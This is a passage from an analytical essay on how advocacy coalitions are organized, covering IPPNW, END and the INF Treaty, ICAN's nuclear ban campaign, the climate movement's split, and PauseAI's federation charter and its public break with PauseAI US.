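The Soviet affiliate also made people doubt IPPNW's independence. Soviet members could not safely attack their government's nuclear policy as American members could. IPPNW addressed only nuclear war and avoided other disputes, such as those over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan or the internal exile of the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov. When the federation won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, critics pointed out that Chazov had signed a public denunciation of Sakharov in 1973, and leading Christian Democrats in Western Europe protested against the award.

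Unlike International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), European Nuclear Disarmament (END) blamed both superpowers and sought out independent activists in the Soviet bloc, such as members of the Czechoslovak group Charter 77. The official Soviet Peace Committee accused END of dividing the peace movement. END could defend its independence more easily than IPPNW could, but it lacked IPPNW's access to Soviet leaders, and the activists it met in the East risked arrest.

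Groups without a Soviet affiliate also came under suspicion. In November 1982 President Ronald Reagan alleged that foreign agents had helped instigate the Freeze. According to Wittner, an FBI report released the following March found no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated the Freeze. IPPNW would probably have faced similar accusations even without Chazov, but his Party post made them more plausible.

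### The dispute over the INF Treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. In *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, Gassert, Geiger and Wentker quote Reagan's boast that, unlike previous treaties, the INF Treaty "didn't simply codify the status quo".

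Both sides of the argument over nuclear weapons claimed the credit. The Nation's *The Peace Movement Won the INF Treaty* credits the campaigners in its title. George H. W. Bush, Reagan's vice-president and successor, said in 1992 that the government had ignored the "nuclear freeze crowd" and succeeded through strength.

In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner draws on memoirs, archives and interviews with officials to dispute Bush's account. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union removed its existing ones. Some officials said the government had designed the offer for the Soviets to reject, since it asked them to give up 1,100 missiles in exchange for missiles the United States had not yet built. Reagan traced the proposal to "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". On the night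 of the announcement, a senior American diplomat joked to Mary Kaldor, one of END's leaders, that the idea had come from the movement's banners.

Protest also made it harder for the United States to abandon the talks. Secretary of State George Shultz recalled that European voters would accept the missiles only if they believed the negotiations were real. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the American arms control agency, described Western European governments as "scared to death" of their publics. The Dutch government put off its decision on deployment until 1985, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty before any cruise missiles reached the Netherlands.

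At first Gorbachev would agree to a missile treaty only if Reagan also limited the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his planned defence against missiles. In February 1987 he dropped that condition. According to notes of a Politburo meeting that Wittner cites, Gorbachev told his colleagues that this would be their response to public opinion around the world. Some officials had expected the Soviets to reject the American offer, but Shultz thought that withdrawing it at that point would be "political dynamite".

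Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* looks for the influence of transnational networks of scientists and physicians on the Soviet side, from the Khrushchev era into the 1990s. It disputes the view that Reagan deserves sole credit for ending the Cold War. Physics Today's review describes the book as a powerful argument that these networks influenced policy in both the United States and the Soviet Union.

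A network of Soviet and American scientists formed around the Committee of Soviet Scientists, which the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov organized after Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1983. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* says the committee built ties with American scientists and advised against copying SDI because countermeasures would cost much less. A government that believed it could defeat SDI cheaply had less reason to delay a missile treaty over it. Sakharov, whom Gorbachev released from exile in December 1986, also argued publicly for separating the treaty from SDI shortly before Gorbachev did so.

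In a 1995 article, "The Paradox of State Strength", Evangelista argued that the Soviet Union's centralized government made it hard for outsiders to be heard but could act quickly once its leader was persuaded. In the United States, campaigners could reach officials and legislators more easily, but these had less power to change policy on their own. If Evangelista is right, IPPNW's access through Chazov was more valuable than similar access in Washington would have been.

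The opposing account starts from the movement's failure to stop the missiles. West Germany's parliament approved deployment in November 1983, and the first Pershings arrived within days. They could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, and Gorbachev later compared them to a pistol held to his country's head. If the protesters had blocked deployment, the United States would have had no new missiles in Europe to trade away.

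Supporters of this account also point to the Soviet economy, which was struggling to sustain the arms race even before oil prices collapsed in 1986. Economic decline explains why Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West, but it explains the INF Treaty less well, because medium-range missiles were only a small part of Soviet military spending.

Former Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, denied that American military power had intimidated them, but they had an obvious reason to deny it. The American officials who told Wittner that protest had affected their decisions are more convincing because they had less to gain. Their testimony shows that the movement influenced what the United States offered, but not that the Soviets would have accepted the offer without the deployments.

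Some campaigners doubt that the demonstrations achieved much. NuclearBan.US's *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty* says that American nuclear policy did not change between 1981 and 1984, and that the peace movement nearly collapsed after Reagan's re-election. It points instead to the boycotts and divestment campaigns of the later 1980s. None of the officials whom Wittner quotes mentions those campaigns. The claim that policy did not change is also hard to reconcile with the zero option and the opening of talks on long-range missiles in 1982.

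The most plausible explanation combines parts of both accounts. Protest helps explain why the United States proposed removing all the missiles and kept negotiating, while the deployments gave the Soviets a reason to accept. The treaty also needed a Soviet leader willing to drop the link to SDI. The movement had no headquarters to direct the separate campaigns in Europe and America, but governments felt their combined effect because NATO had to keep several countries in agreement.

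Wittner credits the nuclear Freeze campaign and its allies with largely achieving the campaign's demands by the early 1990s. But the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so the arms race might have stopped by then without any campaign.

### From a doctors' federation to ICAN

The anti-nuclear coalition ICAN began as an attempt to revive this movement. In 2005 Ron McCoy, a Malaysian obstetrician and former IPPNW co-president, proposed a campaign modelled on the coalition that won a landmine ban in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China.

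*ICAN's Origins* (Hawkins, Sweeney and Ruff, 2019) describes how the idea for the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) spread from a group of campaigners in Melbourne. The international council of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) unanimously endorsed the idea in 2006, and an Australian family foundation paid for the first office. IPPNW and its Australian affiliate also took on the fundraising, accounts and hiring, work that each member of a new coalition often leaves to the others.

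As a coalition, ICAN could admit trade unions and churches, which a federation of medical groups could not. NuclearBan.US reports that after ten years ICAN had more than 450 member organizations and an international office with three full-time and two part-time staff. In 2025, according to its annual report, ICAN had 731 partners in 113 countries and spent about 2.3 million Swiss francs, 63% of it on staff. Its spending was roughly a fiftieth of Greenpeace International's income that year.

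ICAN's centre has considerable power despite its small budget. Under ICAN's published rules (ICAN, 2025), a steering group of eight to twelve partner organizations sets policy and strategy and supervises the executive director. Each member has one vote, and a simple majority decides if they cannot reach consensus. Other partners can apply for a seat, but the existing steering group chooses new members. Hundreds of partners therefore have no vote on the campaign's policy or on who leads it.

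Partners accept this partly because ICAN asks little of them. They must support the ban treaty, identify publicly with the campaign, keep its staff informed and remain non-violent. They may skip any joint action and pursue other goals, as long as they do not undermine the common one. The steering group can remove a partner that breaks these conditions. ICAN thus comes close to Wong's model of a central agenda and local tactics.

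IPPNW gave up control of the campaign it had started and now holds one seat on the steering group. It can still make its own statements, as its co-president Kati Juva did at the treaty's first review conference in December 2026. The Dutch group PAX, which grew out of IKV's merger with a Catholic peace group, also has a seat on the steering group.

### The steps to a ban

ICAN at first called for a convention to eliminate nuclear weapons, which would have required the participation of the countries that had them. By 2010 it had settled on a simpler treaty banning the weapons, which other countries could adopt on their own. Hawkins and colleagues explain that the founders had given up waiting for nuclear-armed states to disarm and wanted the majority without such weapons to take the initiative.

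A grant from Norway's government helped ICAN hire staff in Geneva. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria each hosted a conference on what nuclear weapons do to people, and ICAN coordinated the civil-society groups that attended. The conferences moved the discussion from military strategy, on which nuclear-armed governments had the most expertise, to burns, radiation and famine, which doctors and survivors could speak about with authority.

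In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiations. The talks followed the Assembly's rules, so a two-thirds majority could adopt a text. The UN's usual forum for disarmament treaties works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

The nuclear-armed states and every NATO member except the Netherlands stayed away from the conference that negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Dutch parliament had pressed its government to take part after PAX and other Dutch campaigners gathered signatures. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands voted against it because it considered the treaty incompatible with its NATO obligations.

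The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, 90 days after the fiftieth ratification. It now has 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and neither has any NATO member.

### Milestone or empty majority

NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* summarizes opposing views of the treaty. Supporters consider it a milestone because it puts nuclear weapons in the same legal category as chemical and biological ones. Opponents call it divisive and fear it could undermine the older Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which most nuclear-armed states and nearly all others have joined.

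The supporters' case depends on the treaty influencing governments and companies that reject it. ICAN's founders cite the landmine ban, which they say affected even countries that never joined. ICAN and PAX report that the number of financial institutions with significant investments in nuclear weapons producers fell by 23% after the nuclear ban entered into force, but this figure counts investors and does not measure how much money the producers lost. The landmine precedent has also weakened, because Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states recently left that treaty.

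The opponents can point out that, by ICAN's own account, six nuclear-armed states enlarged their arsenals in 2025 and all nine were modernizing them. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) reports that 33 of 45 states in Asia support the treaty, but the region's five nuclear-armed states oppose it, as do Japan and South Korea, which rely on American protection.

The claim that the ban damages the NPT is harder to support. The last three NPT review conferences ended without agreement, but the first of them took place in 2015, before negotiations on the ban had begun. Frustration with the NPT was one reason other countries wanted a new treaty.

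The nuclear ban treaty's review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration rejecting nuclear deterrence, according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The parties also agreed to create an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons use and testing, but postponed a trust fund to pay for it, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports. The treaty can therefore get its members to cooperate even if it does not affect anyone's arsenal.

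ICAN won the treaty it asked for because it had chosen a demand that its opponents, including the nuclear-armed states, could not veto. But a treaty that could be adopted without those states does not bind them, and no warheads have been dismantled under it. The INF Treaty had only two original parties, but they owned the missiles it banned and destroyed thousands of them, though they kept most of their nuclear weapons.

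ICAN has also relied on governments, though differently from IPPNW. Its donors in 2025 included Austria, Malta and New Zealand, all parties to the treaty, so critics can question its independence from them. But Austrian campaigners can criticize their government openly, which Chazov could not do in Moscow.

### The split in the climate movement

Climate Action Network tried to hold a broad coalition together through years of negotiations on detailed questions. It has regional nodes for areas such as Europe, South Asia, Latin America and the Arab world, and some countries have their own nodes. The nodes bring together groups that know their governments' positions, while the international secretariat helps them agree on common positions.

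Climate campaigners struggled to agree on carbon markets, which let countries or companies pay for emission cuts elsewhere instead of making all the cuts themselves. Many large environmental groups were willing to work on improving the markets' rules. Critics, including many groups from the global South, thought the markets let rich countries avoid their responsibilities and threatened the land rights of people living in forests.

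At the UN talks in Bali in December 2007, some of these critics founded Climate Justice Now!, a separate network whose members included Friends of the Earth International and the peasant movement La Via Campesina. It opposed carbon trading, wanted countries to leave fossil fuels in the ground and demanded that rich countries pay for the damage they had caused. The two networks later shared the speaking time that the UN gives environmental organizations, so governments heard two positions instead of one.

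The critics lost little by leaving the common platform because they were independent organizations. Climate Action Network could have kept them only by weakening its position on carbon markets or refusing to take one. Either choice would have made it less useful to members lobbying on the details.

Jennifer Hadden's book *Networks in Contention* studies the division among climate campaigners before the 2009 Copenhagen summit. Hadden interviewed activists, observed their work and mapped the ties between their organizations. According to Busby's review, the book argues that relationships within coalitions help determine which tactics organizations use. At the summit, some groups lobbied inside the conference centre while others tried to hold a people's assembly on its grounds. The summit ended without a binding agreement, but disputes between governments, especially over the obligations of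 the United States and China, explain that failure better than the campaigners' split does.

### Copying the protests of partners

Hadden and Jasny, in *The power of peers*, tested whether climate organizations copy one another's protests. They combined a record of protest events with data on the ties between organizations. They counted an event only if it concerned climate change and either targeted an international institution or took place in several countries at once. The record misses small protests, but other organizations probably wouldn't have noticed those.

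Hadden and Jasny used network autocorrelation models, which are regressions that include the behaviour of an organization's contacts as one of the possible explanations. In simplified form:

tendency to protest = a + b × (share of partners that have already protested) + effects of the organization's own characteristics

If three of an organization's four partners have protested, the share is 0.75. A positive b means organizations are more likely to protest when a larger share of their partners have done so, after accounting for the other characteristics in the model.

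Hadden and Jasny compared the influence of two kinds of peer organizations. Adjacent organizations have a direct tie, such as working together. Equivalent organizations occupy similar positions in the network but may have no contact, like two national groups that both work with the same international office. Organizations were more likely to adopt protest tactics if adjacent organizations had already done so, but the choices of equivalent organizations had no apparent influence.

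But organizations do not choose their partners at random. A group already considering a blockade may seek out others with experience of blockades, and in the model this could look like copying. Using partners' earlier actions reduces this problem but does not remove it. The study also has qualitative evidence that peers influence an organization's decisions, which makes copying more plausible.

If the finding is right, a split can widen by itself. Groups that leave a coalition work more with one another, so they see more of the tactics they already favour and less of the alternatives. A central body that wants to limit a tactic would need to track which members organize events together, since a rule in its charter may influence members less than a trusted partner does.

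Such ties can also re-form. WWF, Oxfam and Greenpeace usually lobbied inside the negotiations, but at the UN talks in Warsaw in November 2013, six years after Bali, they walked out with Friends of the Earth. The organizations had to plan the protest together, but the walkout is not evidence of who influenced whom, because they were all reacting to the same stalled talks.

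## How campaigns on frontier AI are organized

Most of the groups that want an international agreement on frontier AI are less than four years old and are still working out who may speak for them. PauseAI has gone furthest towards a formal federation. Within six months of adopting a charter, it broke publicly with the group that used its name in the United States.

### From a Discord server to a chief executive

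Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as a server on the chat platform Discord and held weekly calls with the first volunteers. Some of them then started groups in their own countries, often alone, by handing out flyers or contacting politicians. Da Rui and Fournes compare this early growth to a random walk, because a group could end when one or two people became busy or moved away.

PauseAI says its coordinated protests in May 2024, held before an AI summit in Seoul, took place in 13 countries. In 2025 more than 50 people attended PauseAI's first training conference, PauseCon, in London. In a newsletter that September, PauseAI announced funding from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and advertised four paid jobs. It then had over 600 members, with chapters in 13 countries.

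PauseAI's centre already controlled the wording of the common demand. In the same newsletter, it removed the word "temporary" from its call for a pause because some readers thought it implied that AI would soon be safe. The new text asks governments for a treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. More than 700 people had signed the old version, and PauseAI told them how to withdraw their names.

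PauseAI made other decisions in a less orderly way. About twenty people led it, and a different group of them attended each meeting. In December 2025 a small paid team took over. Maxime Fournes, who had spent nearly two years building PauseAI France without pay, became chief executive, and two directors took charge of organizing and communications. Meindertsma joined the board that supervises them. The team also moved decisions from Discord to a written database, on the principle that an unrecorded decision does not exist. A central organization can hardly hold a chapter to a policy that only the participants in one chat have seen.

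PauseAI's senior volunteers and chapter leaders now advise its executive team through a council, which Da Rui and Fournes describe as giving them input but not a vote. The chapters therefore seem to have less formal power over their centre than Greenpeace's affiliates have over theirs, and much less than the members of Friends of the Earth International have.

### A charter with unfinished controls

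The new team adopted version 1.0 of a Federation Charter on 26 March 2026. In it, PauseAI Global (2026), the international body, promises to support local groups and chapters "while respecting their sovereignty". The charter divides the network into three tiers, which differ in maturity, accountability and the support they receive.

A local PauseAI group can be an informal gathering in one city, but it needs approval from the head of the country's chapter or the international organizing director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on its website. A chapter must show that it can run sustained campaigns, keep a core team together and consistently meet PauseAI's standards. It has all the duties of a local group and more responsibility for the movement's reputation, and it gets more help in return.

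Every chapter also adopts the same core values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. It may add to these documents but not contradict them. National groups run their own events, lobbying and press work. PauseAI says they should follow the global strategy but adapt it to their country.

This resembles the structure Wendy Wong recommends, with a central agenda and local tactics. In practice, chapters also have some freedom to choose their demands. PauseAI Germany wrote its own public statement asking the government to support "red lines", limits that AI developers must never cross, and 152 professors signed it. Red lines are a more modest demand than a pause, but Fournes counts them among the policies the movement should help to pass, so the statement did not contradict the common position.

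Outsiders can tell who speaks for PauseAI because press requests and political contacts go to particular people. A local group refers regional media to its national chapter, and the chapter refers national or important requests to the international communications director. Benjamin Schmidt, who co-leads PauseAI Germany, says that a local group with such a request would contact him and he would contact the centre. German politicians deal mainly with the chapter's other co-leader.

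Chapters use the PauseAI name under a licence that the centre can revoke. Da Rui and Fournes present the licence as protection against what they call capture or drift, in which newcomers pull a chapter away from its purpose. They have reason to worry, since a director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in human extinction than in other complaints about AI.

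In June 2026 the centre did not yet fully control the tools behind the licence. It was still arranging to own the web domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on, so that it could withdraw them, and the database for tracking contacts with supporters and officials was unfinished. PauseAI had earlier described national groups as typically having their own website, accounts and legal entity. A chapter that lost its licence that summer might therefore have kept its followers and mailing list and used them to explain its side.

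### Three years on $600,000

PauseAI spent less than $600,000 between its founding and June 2026, or roughly $200,000 a year. It estimates that it needs $300,000 a year just to keep its executive team and hold two conferences. With about $1 million, it could hire regional organizers and a fundraiser and support new chapters, especially in Asia, where it has no organized presence. With $3.5 million, it could pay for advertising and for lobbyists in several capitals.

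Twelve chapters took part in PauseAI's first campaign across the federation, which concerned the AI summit in India in early 2026. Supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries, partly through a tool that lets a person write to a politician in under a minute. It was the first time PauseAI had been able to count participants. A second campaign used fears about jobs to introduce people to the larger dangers. In France, it led to three simultaneous demonstrations, more than a thousand emails and a survey that Le Monde reported.

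These campaigns provide little evidence about whether the charter works. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that chapters carried out most of the visible work of early 2026 and had planned much of it before the reform. The twelve-chapter campaign does show that the groups could act together. Nobody has published evidence that the emails changed a government's position.

In June 2026 PauseAI had enough money to last until October. Soon afterwards da Rui and Fournes reported a significant donation that would add about two months. If the money ran out, they planned to return to a volunteer-run structure.

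Such a failure would have affected the chapters unequally. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff. PauseAI Australia runs on volunteers, who say they would carry on without the centre, though with less help. PauseAI UK was more exposed. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the chapter costs about £100,000 a year, and its grant from the centre ran only to the end of June 2026, with no confirmed funding after that.

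PauseAI was still active after October. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts attendance at its 21 November rally for a moratorium at about 1,000, more than three times the size of its largest protest before the summer. A group can draw a crowd without paying staff, so the turnout doesn't prove that the funding problem is over. Four days after the rally, Gates, who used to work full-time in grassroots advocacy, described such groups as badly underfunded and urged donors to act within weeks instead of months. Gates also warned that a group short of money can become too cautious to use an opportunity.

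### What the London marchers agreed on

The earlier record was a march in London in February 2026, when about 300 people walked from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI organized it with groups that care mainly about the harm AI already does. The BBC and MIT Technology Review covered it, and newspapers in several countries ran photographs of placards demanding a pause.

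The day ended with a citizens' assembly. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who had come because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". If that is right, coalition members with different worries can agree on one demand through discussion, without a central body imposing it.

A marcher who commented on their post disputes this. Participants sat at tables of about eight and told each other what worried them about AI. One person from each table read out a list, and at the end somebody combined the lists into a longer one. The marcher saw no convergence and did not think anyone had changed their mind. Extinction appeared on several lists because some people at those tables already believed in the danger. The organizing groups had agreed on the pause before the march began.

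The marcher's version is more detailed and fits how groups usually prepare a joint protest, though one person could not hear every table. In that account, the march was an ordinary coalition, in which leaders negotiate the demand and supporters bring their own reasons, rather than a spontaneous conversion. The agreement was still useful because groups with different concerns had publicly asked for the same thing.

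The same marcher was troubled that PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned extinction, and had noticed that British campaigns aimed at members of parliament also left it out. PauseAI's published positions do refer to threats to civilization, so the omission was a choice of emphasis. But in Australia, volunteers who meet politicians or journalists try to bring every conversation back to extinction.

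Campaigners disagree about which approach works. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites surveys by the Seismic Foundation of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Warnings about extinction became more common over the same period. The essay recommends other messages for the public, but credits the extinction argument with winning over parliamentarians. The warnings may not have caused the fall in concern, since people also grew used to AI in those years. Still, the essay gives a reason why a speaker at a march might begin with a different argument from a volunteer in a minister's office.

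### Two organizations with one name

The American group began as part of the same effort. In 2023 The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* introduced Elmore as the leader of the movement in the United States. She had organized two protests within a few months, one against Meta for letting anyone download its language models.

Elmore's organization, PauseAI US, is incorporated separately in California. Its status as a 501(c)(3) charity helps it raise money from Americans. One prospective donor considered giving to it in 2026 partly because most of the donor's money was in a donor-advised fund, an account for giving to recognized charities. PauseAI US divides its work between building a grassroots movement and lobbying. By June 2026 it had three employees, who were arranging for volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts.

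The groups' similar names caused confusion early on. In late 2024, Elmore had to explain in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* which group readers of a charity forum would be voting for, because the forum's database listed her under "PauseAI". She described PauseAI as the name of the whole movement and her own group as "the official PauseAI of the United States". In early 2026, the international body's website still gave PauseAI US as an example of the national organizations in its network.

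PauseAI US predates the charter, and there is no public sign that it accepted the brand licence. PauseAI could therefore disown PauseAI US but had no obvious way to take back the name. A lawsuit would have been uncertain because American courts give great weight to who has used a name in the United States. They might also have found that PauseAI had supervised the use of its name too little, as in the Freecycle case.

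Both groups wanted a pause and accepted supporters who wanted one for different reasons. PauseAI US drew artists worried about copyright, actors worried about digital copies of themselves, and people who feared extinction. The groups differed over how to treat people who work for AI companies or cooperate with them.

Elmore criticizes such people publicly and by name. "It's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them," she wrote in June 2026. She added that the people who needed to hear this would not accept any polite way of saying it. She also said that her posts represented the worldview of PauseAI US.

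By then she had decided that trying to convince effective altruists was no longer worth her time. Their movement tries to do the most good with its money and time, and it has supplied much of the funding for AI safety. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she recalls coming to this conclusion after she answered demanding questions for a fundraising contest and ranked well but did not receive the prize money, though some readers donated separately. The leaders of the international body were still trying to convince effective altruists, and in June they asked them for money.

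### The disendorsement

That appeal for funds made the dispute public. Da Rui and Fournes began the appeal with a note that PauseAI US was "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach", and hardly mentioned the American group again. Dave Kasten, who works on AI safety, replied that nobody could judge PauseAI without knowing about PauseAI US, and that the two had been closely linked from the start.

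Kasten had a personal grievance against Elmore, who had repeatedly attacked Kasten for attending a conference where employees of the AI company Anthropic were present and, by Kasten's account, had made a comparison with supporters of slavery. Kasten had asked both organizations several times to object to such attacks and said both had refused. Kasten would not give PauseAI money while it shared a name with Elmore's group, PauseAI US, but had told some donors that PauseAI US suited their values.

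The development director of PauseAI US then joined the discussion under the other organization's appeal, defending Elmore and inviting a reader to donate to PauseAI US. Kasten pointed out that this looked odd for two groups that insisted they were separate. Another commenter thought that no disclaimer could solve the problem, and that each group would get credit for the other's successes and blame for its mistakes until one of them changed its name.

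PauseAI responded with a statement that Fournes emailed to supporters, probably in the first days of September 2026, since people were debating it online by 4 September. Its central sentence reads, "PauseAI officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership." The statement did not disendorse the group's members, and PauseAI added that it looked forward to working with people in the United States. This left room for a reconciliation under other leaders, or for Americans to organize directly with the international body.

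PauseAI gave three main reasons for opposing attacks on people's character. It considered them incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. It did not think it could build a broad movement on personal drama and shaming. It also believed that the AI safety community was beginning to favour a pause, and wanted to make it easy for people to change their minds. Members could still point out harmful actions, so long as they treated the actions, not the people, as the problem.

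PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* had already explained why the group did not use personal attacks. Treating such attacks as a breach of nonviolence was more surprising, but it meant PauseAI could apply a penalty it had already announced. In June, da Rui and Fournes had listed the dangers to the movement and the response to each, and the response to any group that advocated violence was to dissociate from it publicly.

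Its leaders also had recent reasons to fear being associated with violence. After an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, Fortune profiled PauseAI together with Stop AI, a separate protest group. A cofounder of Stop AI had reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence during a dispute with a colleague, whom he allegedly assaulted before disappearing. Stop AI said it had removed him in 2025 and had always been nonviolent. Elmore had not advocated violence, but a hurried journalist might not check which pause group had said what.

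### Was PauseAI right about character?

Elmore's defenders argued that if AI could soon kill everyone, people who knowingly help to build it are doing something terrible, and a movement that treats them as respectable colleagues does not seem to believe its own warnings. Elmore also argued that polite criticism is easy to ignore, that an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that her posts bring in donors and recruits. Her development director added that people who join AI companies otherwise hear almost nothing but congratulations.

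One supporter said that Elmore's bluntness made it easier for others to criticize AI researchers in milder terms. Any such benefit, known as a radical flank effect, is less likely when both groups are called PauseAI.

Elmore had also proposed something like the Nuremberg trials for people at AI companies, to be held if a disaster made the danger plain. Critics took this as a threat to punish people under laws that did not exist when they acted. They thought it would discourage researchers inside the companies from producing evidence that campaigners could use. A defender of the idea replied that civilized societies hold fair trials instead of resorting to violence, and that laws against recklessly endangering others might already apply.

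Some of the sharpest critics of PauseAI's statement also disliked Elmore's conduct. They found it absurd to count an insult as a kind of violence. A person's actions are also the best evidence of their character, so a movement that may discuss only actions cannot say whether a chief executive with a record of broken promises deserves trust. They thought PauseAI should have objected that Elmore's accusations were often unfair or badly argued. One critic suspected that PauseAI chose a vaguer principle to avoid upsetting large donors, some of whom reportedly kept away from it because of PauseAI US.

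Others defended the principle as a rule for organizations. An organization can check whether a company kept a promise, but it cannot check what the company's chief executive feels, and its members will disagree about that. When an organization condemns somebody's character, it commits all its members to that judgment, whereas individuals can make such judgments in their own names.

A federation has good reason to limit its official accounts to claims it can verify, and this rule would have covered Elmore's posts because she presented them as her group's view. This is a better argument than the one PauseAI made, and it does not depend on stretching the meaning of violence. PauseAI's broader wording may cause problems if a chapter wants to call an executive dishonest after a proven lie.

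The shared name had meanwhile confused people who wanted to help. A volunteer who had previously spent time with PauseAI applied to start a local chapter in the United States and was still waiting more than a month later, when the statement arrived. The volunteer realized only around then that the application had gone to the other organization. Not knowing which group to work for, the volunteer advertised a coffee meetup instead. In Britain, someone hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they thought it endorsed Elmore's approach.

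People who followed the dispute suggested several ways it could end. A donor might pay Elmore to start a new group under a more combative name and leave the name "PauseAI US" to the international body. PauseAI could change its own name, the only option entirely within its power, but it would lose the recognition it had built over three years and, some thought, reward the conduct it had condemned. Donors might also stop funding PauseAI US, and it would close.

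For now, PauseAI has disowned the leaders of the main pause group in the United States, where most frontier AI companies are based. It would have to build any new American chapter alongside Elmore's group, which has almost the same name. That group lost an endorsement but kept its legal entity, staff and access to Congress.

### ControlAI's employees

This dispute could hardly have arisen at ControlAI, because its campaigners in different countries work for one organization, which can tell an employee to delete a post. It sets one demand, that nobody should build superintelligence, and its staff present it to lawmakers. Supporters can use its letter templates without forming a local group that speaks in its name.

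In a pilot project, ControlAI's staff sent unsolicited emails to members of both houses of the British Parliament. They spoke with 70, and 31 agreed to publicly oppose the development of superintelligence. The campaign, run by a team of three, later passed a hundred supporters. These politicians came from several parties, but a public statement commits them to much less than a vote on a law would.

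A staff of this size can keep to one message and learn quickly from each meeting, but it offers less to the many people who want to do something themselves. One guide for volunteers praised ControlAI's strategy above any other group's, but reported that ControlAI was only starting to build the capacity to take on large numbers of volunteers. By contrast, about 200 people a month apply to volunteer with PauseAI, and some chapters cannot train them fast enough.

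Da Rui and Fournes argue that briefings alone will not be enough. They think ControlAI can persuade a politician, but organized voters have to make it safe for that politician to act. At PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, the Green member Saskia Bricmont agreed with the campaigners but asked them for more public support.

A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, countered that the American government had banned Fable, an Anthropic model, without any visible public campaign. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without pressure from voters, but he expected an international treaty to need that pressure because one administration can quickly undo what another did alone. The ban shows that a few well-placed officials can act faster than a movement, but it doesn't show that they would accept lasting limits on their own country's companies.

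PauseAI and ControlAI often help each other. PauseAI UK and ControlAI planned a book launch together in 2025, and German campaigners from both organizations attended an event in the Bundestag together in 2026. They can cooperate without deciding who leads because each has its own name and task. PauseAI and PauseAI US were just as separate legally, but they never had such a clear division of names and tasks.

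### Walkouts and coalitions

On 20 October 2026, activists held rallies in 50 American cities and on college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) names the organizer as Irreplaceable, a non-profit that climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labour unions founded two months earlier. The group wants Congress to regulate AI and aims to "give voice to anxiety and anger" about the technology.

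Irreplaceable grew quickly because its founders had experience and contacts from older movements. It set the date and the demand, and protesters added their own complaints. Outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, some signs were about data centres' water use. Only about two dozen people came to that rally, so the number of cities is a better indication of the organizers' reach than of the size of the crowds.

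Da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI do not want the public to see their movement as hostile to technology, and they keep their distance from groups that build on general anger at AI. Irreplaceable tries to build a majority from that anger. Its approach can reach people who have never heard of superintelligence, but Congress could satisfy many of them with rules on water or jobs without restricting frontier training.

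The Pro-Human AI Coalition works through institutions instead of street protests. Its founders include Tomicah Tillemann, its chief executive; Frank McCourt, a businessman; and Anthony Aguirre, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute. It calls for AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair", a goal broad enough for all its members to share. Members can then work on narrower projects, such as coordinating policy, designing alternative AI systems or bringing together countries other than the United States and China.

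*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 required even less cooperation, because signatories only had to accept a finished text and had no further obligations to one another. The Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America both endorsed it, though they would probably agree on little else. PauseAI and ControlAI also signed without having to change their own demands.

| Campaign | Who sets the demand | What it asks for | Who carries it out |
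|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | The central team, with advice from chapter leaders | A treaty to pause the training of the most powerful systems | Volunteers and a few paid organizers in national chapters |
| PauseAI US | Its own leadership under Elmore | A pause on frontier AI | Three employees and local volunteers |
| ControlAI | Its central leadership | No superintelligence | Paid staff |
| Irreplaceable | The non-profit and its founders | A freeze and federal laws | Local protesters |
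| Pro-Human AI Coalition | Its leaders and member organizations | Safe, democratized and fair AI | Members, through joint projects |

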